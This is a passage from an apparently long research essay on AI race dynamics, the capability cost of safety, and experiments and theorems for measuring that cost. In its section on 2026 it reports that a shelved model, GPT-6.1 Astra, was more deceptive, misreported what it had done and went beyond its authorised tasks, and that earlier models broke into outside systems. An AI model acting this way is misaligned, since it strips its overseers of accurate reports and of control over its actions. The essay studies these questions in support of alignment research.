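The table shows the chance of disaster, which depends on how much capability safety takes away relative to the differences between competitors. Suppose safety required training on inferred rewards, and this lowered a mathematics test score by ten points, near the top of the measured range. If scores could differ by 100 points, five bitter rivals would all accept the loss. If scores could differ by only ten, they would choose a safety level of 0.2. The teams in this model choose once and only one can win, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions.

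In this model, the race is more dangerous when all teams know one another's capabilities, because the leader has to cut its safety if a rival is close behind. For five bitter rivals at μ = 4, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 45%.

That result depends on the teams choosing only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety improves at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, where 1 is a firm's top speed, and the firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced of them gets ahead of safety. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β. Firms that start level with safety do better by pacing together, at the speed of safety, than by racing together when

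λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the effective rate of disaster while they race. If racing raises profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half the top speed, pacing is better once the risk exceeds about 10% a year.

For both firms to pace, each still has to expect the other to hold back. At low risk, racing is stable and pacing is not. Over a middle range of risk, both are stable, so the firms can end up racing even though both would prefer to pace. At high risk, racing is no longer stable. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

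A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers whether rival firms trust each other to stop. If each firm thinks it likely that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked by an interviewer in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

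People behave in a similar way in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more but built up a risk to themselves. Their choices depended on their attitude to risk, but also on what their opponent did, how they had started and their fear of falling behind.

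Better alignment methods reduce the performance a developer loses by making a system safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this makes everyone safer because it is equivalent to a larger μ. But a developer may instead use the gain to build a more capable system. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which this can cancel the whole safety benefit. A breakthrough makes every system safer at a given level of performance, but competing firms respond by building more powerful and riskier systems until the risk returns to its original level.

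This happens mostly when firms are already somewhat careful and still have room to raise performance. Firms that care little about safety have already raised performance as far as they can afford, so a cheaper precaution makes them safer. Fudenberg and Koh's first paper reaches a more hopeful result, that faster progress in safety always favours pacing, but it assumes that firms can't change how fast safety improves. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their budgets between safety and performance, and the price of computing power affects how much goes to each.

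### Giving up capability in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

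The last of these faults resembles a robot in the off-switch game acting when it should have waited. Training a model to keep going when a task gets hard might also make it less inclined to stop and ask, but the news reports do not establish that this happened, or suggest that OpenAI had trained Astra to infer goals as an assistance game would. Like the measured taxes, the decision is evidence about safety in general.

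OpenAI also accepted limits on training. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that, in the week before the announcement, the company said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools, after a summer in which its models had broken into outside systems. The newspaper calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Earlier in September, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had supported the idea.

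OpenAI shelved Astra because it did not meet the company's standard for release, so the company could not sell the model's extra persistence. For a developer that keeps to such a standard, the alternative to a model that loses a few points by asking first is a model that earns nothing. If a rival releases its own version of Astra anyway, the lost points again put the model that asks first at a disadvantage.

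## Experiments and theorems that could measure the cost

Nobody knows how much capability a large model would lose by inferring its goal, partly because most experiments train only two or three of the agents that the comparison needs. Many leave out an agent trained on the reward an ordinary designer would write.

### Four agents and one hidden reward

Suppose researchers want a model to write programs, and the true reward is the share of 200 tests that a program passes. The programmers who help with the training know what the programs are for, but they never see the tests. The researchers train four copies of the same model:

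- one receives the true reward after each attempt;
- one receives a proxy reward, such as twenty tests that the programmers wrote;
- one infers the reward from the programmers' comparisons of its attempts;
- one only imitates programs that the programmers wrote.

All four get the same computation and the same number of tuning runs, and the three that practise make the same number of attempts. The last three also get the same amount of people's time, say 50 hours. If writing a program takes 20 minutes and comparing two programs takes 2 minutes, that is enough for 150 programs or 1,500 comparisons. The programmers who write the proxy can spend their 50 hours testing and revising it.

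The researchers then score every copy on new problems, using the hidden tests. Suppose the copy trained on the true reward scores 80, the one trained on the proxy 62, the one that infers the reward 74, and the imitator 55. The goal-inference cost is then 6 points, and inference beats the proxy by 12. The inferring agent's 19-point lead over the imitator would show that it did more than imitate. A fifth copy, trained on a reward with no information about the goal, as in Wen and colleagues' VIGOR, would show how much of the gain came from practice alone.

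The four views differ mostly on how the gaps change, so a single set of scores would not help much in choosing between them. In the table, "cost" means the goal-inference cost.

| View | More human queries | Harder tasks | Larger models | More skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring the goal makes the problem harder | Cost falls slowly | Cost grows fast, above all when many goals are possible | Cost falls only if larger models also plan better | Clear teaching helps, but a gap remains |
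| The extra cost is small | Cost soon falls close to zero | Cost depends on how complicated the goal is | Cost stays small | Little effect if people's mistakes fit the human model |
| Learning from people limits capability | Cost levels off above zero | Cost appears once people stop recognising good work | Cost grows, because only the agent given the reward keeps improving | Cost falls |
| Inferring goals makes agents better | Inference overtakes the proxy after a few queries | Its lead grows as goals get harder to write down | Its lead grows, because stronger agents exploit the proxy more | Its lead survives poor skill if people can still judge results |

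The first and third views both predict a gap that remains after many queries. Researchers could tell them apart by giving the inferring agent more time to plan, which should help if planning is the obstacle, or by replacing the judges with experts, which should help if the judges are the obstacle. The second and fourth views can both be right, since one compares inference with the true reward and the other compares it with a proxy.

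### How the test could mislead

Real judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often simulate the human with a program. If the program chooses by the same formula that the agent assumes, the experiment shows how well inference works when the agent's model of the human is right. The cooking robot that ignored habits would have passed such a test easily, because the simulated people would have had no habits. Testing with real people is better. If that isn't possible, a separate team could build the simulated people from recordings and keep them hidden from whoever designs the agent.

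The data used to infer a reward can also reveal the true one. R-AIRL sorts solutions by whether they match the expert's answer, and RARO's critic receives that answer, so neither experiment shows how well inference works without it. One check is to train a simple program to predict the true reward from everything the inferring agent receives. If its predictions are almost perfect, the agent's inputs effectively contained the true reward.

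The budget for standard reinforcement learning should also include human labour that is easy to miss, such as the hours designers spend rewriting a reward and the hours people spent on demonstrations collected for an earlier project.

Tuning alone can produce a gap. Suppose scores from identical training runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If researchers try 20 equally good settings for one agent and report the best result, that agent will look about 2.8 points better than it is. Choosing settings by the true score also leaks information about the hidden goal. It is safer to choose settings on other tasks and train again before the final test.

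### How many questions and training runs

Fanconi and colleagues' scores for one model on GSM8K, 89.0 with the verified reward and 85.8 with the inferred one, are about 3 points apart and average about 87%. A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of questions that a test needs to detect such a gap. For right-or-wrong answers, when each agent gets its own random questions, it becomes

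n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ) / δ²

where p and q are the two accuracies and δ is the gap between them. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. With accuracies of 88.5% and 85.5%, n is 7.84 × 0.2258 / 0.0009, or about 2,000 questions per agent. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which would detect the gap only 63% of the time.

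Showing that the capability loss is negligible takes far more questions. Detecting a 1-point gap at this accuracy takes nearly 18,000, so a result of "no significant difference" on GSM8K is compatible with a loss of 2 points.

Giving both agents the same questions greatly reduces the number needed, because most questions are easy for both or hard for both, so the agents' scores differ on few of them. Suppose only the first agent is right on 7% of the questions and only the second on 4%. The variance of the difference is then 0.07 + 0.04 − 0.03² = 0.109 per question instead of 0.226, and about 950 questions are enough to detect the 3-point gap. In Miller's example, which makes different assumptions about the scores, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969.

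A language model may also answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this randomness usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question makes much smaller gaps detectable. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Questions that share a passage add less information than separate ones. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error, so the same precision takes nine times as many questions.

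Published rankings often leave out statistical uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant.

Extra test questions measure one pair of trained models more precisely, but another pair, trained the same way from different random starting points, might reverse the result. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 3-point gap takes about six runs of each agent. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it takes about 17. Training four agents at four model sizes, with six runs each, takes 96 runs for one column of the table of predictions. The computation required is probably one reason the published comparisons use small models.

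### Designs that come close

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark for preference-based RL from two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. A program, which they call the teacher, compares clips of behaviour using the true reward. They score each agent by its

normalised return = average reward of the preference-based agent / average reward of RL given the true reward

If standard RL earns a reward of 900 and an agent that has to infer the reward function earns 720, the agent scores 0.8, so having to infer the reward function reduced its reward by a fifth. The benchmark has six teachers.

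| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stoc | Picks the better clip with a probability that rises with the difference in reward |
| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip shows the wanted behaviour |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |

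Lee and colleagues ran every setting ten times and tuned each algorithm separately for each task. Both algorithms learned well from correct answers but often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Stoc errs in just the way the agents' reward models assume, so even a correct human model did not prevent a loss in performance when the answers were noisy and limited in number. On the four-legged walking task, ties and skipped questions helped the agents more than Oracle's perfect answers did.

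B-Pref uses simulated teachers instead of real people, and it doesn't include an agent with a proxy reward or an imitator. Each teacher has only one fault, and none prefers graceful movements to high-scoring ones, although volunteers in one robotics study did.

Sandwiching tests, which Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, use real people. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts score the result at the end. Their scores stand in for the true reward.

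Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chatbot. People had five minutes per question to answer exam questions from the MMLU test and questions about 5,000-word stories from the QuALITY test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
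|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People who can question the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four such people | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but they stayed 12 and 7.5 points below the experts, even when they voted. They could not always tell when they were wrong. On the exam questions, the group's most confident answers were right only 81% of the time.

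These gaps don't measure the capability lost by learning from inferred goals, because Bowman and colleagues did not train the model on what people concluded. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do in the situation the test imitates. They used stored answers instead of live experts, and excluded two of the ten participants for being too good at the tasks. Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments do include training, but use a small model in place of ordinary people. A fuller experiment would train one copy of a model on ordinary people's judgements and another on experts' judgements, then have the experts score both.

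The BASALT competition in Minecraft has the most realistic goals of the three, and its tasks come without a reward function. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), a sister competition about collecting diamonds supplies rewards and tests how little game experience an agent needs. BASALT focuses more on how little human feedback an agent needs, and teams could use any kind of feedback that contractors who know Minecraft can give after less than 30 minutes of instruction. This matters because, according to *BEDD* (2023), human feedback is not essential for working out the task on most benchmarks for learning from people.

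*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes how people judged the 2022 entries and the organisers combined the judgements into TrueSkill ratings, which are similar to Elo ratings. These ratings show which method people prefer, but they can't show how much a method loses by inferring the goal, because nobody had written a true reward to give any entry for comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues' building game does have a computable hidden goal, but they did not test an assistant that knew it. Researchers could run the same methods on both kinds of task. If the methods ranked in the same order on both, a loss in capability measured on the artificial goals would be more believable for the realistic ones.

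### What a theorem would have to show

Experiments measure the cost only on the tasks that researchers pick. A separation theorem would show that the cost is unavoidable on some tasks. It would require a family of tasks of growing size d that an RL agent given the reward can learn with polynomially many samples in d. On the same tasks, any agent inferring the reward would have to fall short by some fixed amount, even after polynomially many environment samples and human queries. The shortfall would have to hold for every realistic human model, because the result is trivial if the person answers at random.

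*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* gives a result close in form to the one needed. Its hard tasks have only two steps, the agent knows where every action leads, and the reward depends on d features. An agent that sees the reward at each step needs on the order of d²/ε² attempts, which is 250,000 for d = 50 and ε = 0.1. An agent that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d. But this gap comes from coarse feedback and would arise even if a designer supplied the reward.

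The same paper shows that an agent can get stuck collecting useless data and never learn if it first fits a reward model to the totals and then explores with it. Estimating the rewards and the value of actions together avoids this. A separation theorem therefore has to cover every algorithm, because a proof that only the two-stage method fails would be little evidence about inference in general.

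Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, an unfinished working paper, attempts a lower bound for biased judges. On a fraction α of questions, the better answer wins 60% of comparisons in one possible world, and the worse answer wins 60% in the other. After n queries, the loss is at least

(γ/4) × exp( −nακ )

where γ is the reward at stake and κ is about 0.08 for these percentages. With α = 5%, the bound is 0.17γ after 100 queries and 0.004γ after 1,000. Read this way, biased judges only raise the number of queries. The set-up in fact implies something stronger. If answer A wins 60% of the time, either A is better or B is better and the judges have it backwards. The judges' answers look identical in both worlds, so more queries cannot help, and any agent must lose at least γ/2 in one of the two. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in a smaller setting. To make it a separation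 theorem, someone would have to show that real judges are like this and that the agent cannot know when.

Supporters of the view that the capability loss is small need a better reduction. In the existing one, by Wang and colleagues, the number of comparisons grows with 1/g², where g is the size of the reward errors that the RL algorithm tolerates. For an arbitrary algorithm that needs C samples, they guarantee only that a modified version tolerates errors of about 1/C, so the number of comparisons grows with C². For 500,000 episodes, ten features and a reward of at most 1 per step, that is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ comparisons.

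With an improved reduction, the number of comparisons needed would depend only on how complicated the goal is, whichever RL algorithm the reduction uses. The reduction would also have to work when the agent doesn't know exactly how people's choices depend on their rewards. It could not remove all the loss caused by bias, because *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* proves a lower bound under which some loss in proportion to the bias is unavoidable.

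### Learning values from an advisor

Most of these guarantees assume that the agent can make a mistake and try again. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that gets one continuous life in a world with traps, which are states that cause a permanent loss. In the paper's example, one action earns a reward of 1 every time, and another leads permanently to a state that earns 0. If the agent can't tell which is which, no algorithm can guarantee avoiding the trap, because the agent has to try one of them.

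Kosoy's agent can delegate a move to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor only has to be "sane", which means it never steps into a trap and has at least some small probability of taking the best action. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. From time to time it picks one at random, weighted by its probability, and follows the best policy under it. Before each move, it checks whether the advisor might make that move under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the move must be safe and the agent makes it; otherwise it delegates.

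For an agent that plans about t steps ahead, the total reward lost grows as t^(3/4) and the number of delegations as t^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent with t = 10,000 loses 10% of the possible reward and delegates 10 times. At t = 100 million, it loses 1% and delegates 100 times. But the constants are very large. The bound on the loss grows as N^(3/2) for N hypotheses, so with 100 hypotheses it guarantees nothing until t exceeds about 10¹².

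This agent sees its reward, so it learns what is safe, not what people want. Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats the harder case, in which only the advisor knows the reward. It proves that an agent that plans far enough ahead can still obtain most of the possible value, even if something can corrupt the advisor, provided the agent can avoid that corruption without losing much. But *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* points out that the hidden reward requires a much better advisor, one whose most likely choice is always the best action. Skalse and Abate needed a similar condition for learning from people when the model of human behavior is wrong.

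For example, suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner always steers it away from the stairs but otherwise steers at random. If the robot can measure its reward for collecting dust, it learns from the owner where not to go and works out the rest by practice. If it has to infer the reward, it still learns to avoid the stairs, but never finds out whether the owner cares about dust. In these theorems, an agent that has to infer its goal needs a more competent teacher than one that can measure its reward. The teacher's competence corresponds to the human-skill column in the four-agent test.

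Kosoy considers even the weaker assumption unrealistic, because it supposes that people can already avoid every catastrophe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a different protocol for learning a user's values, which was then still a hypothesis. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the results on traps to worlds with infinitely many states by letting the agent transfer what it learns between similar situations. Both the reward the agent loses and the number of questions it asks its mentor grow more slowly than the time it spends acting. If the questions grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 in its first 10,000 steps and only 900 more in the next 990,000.
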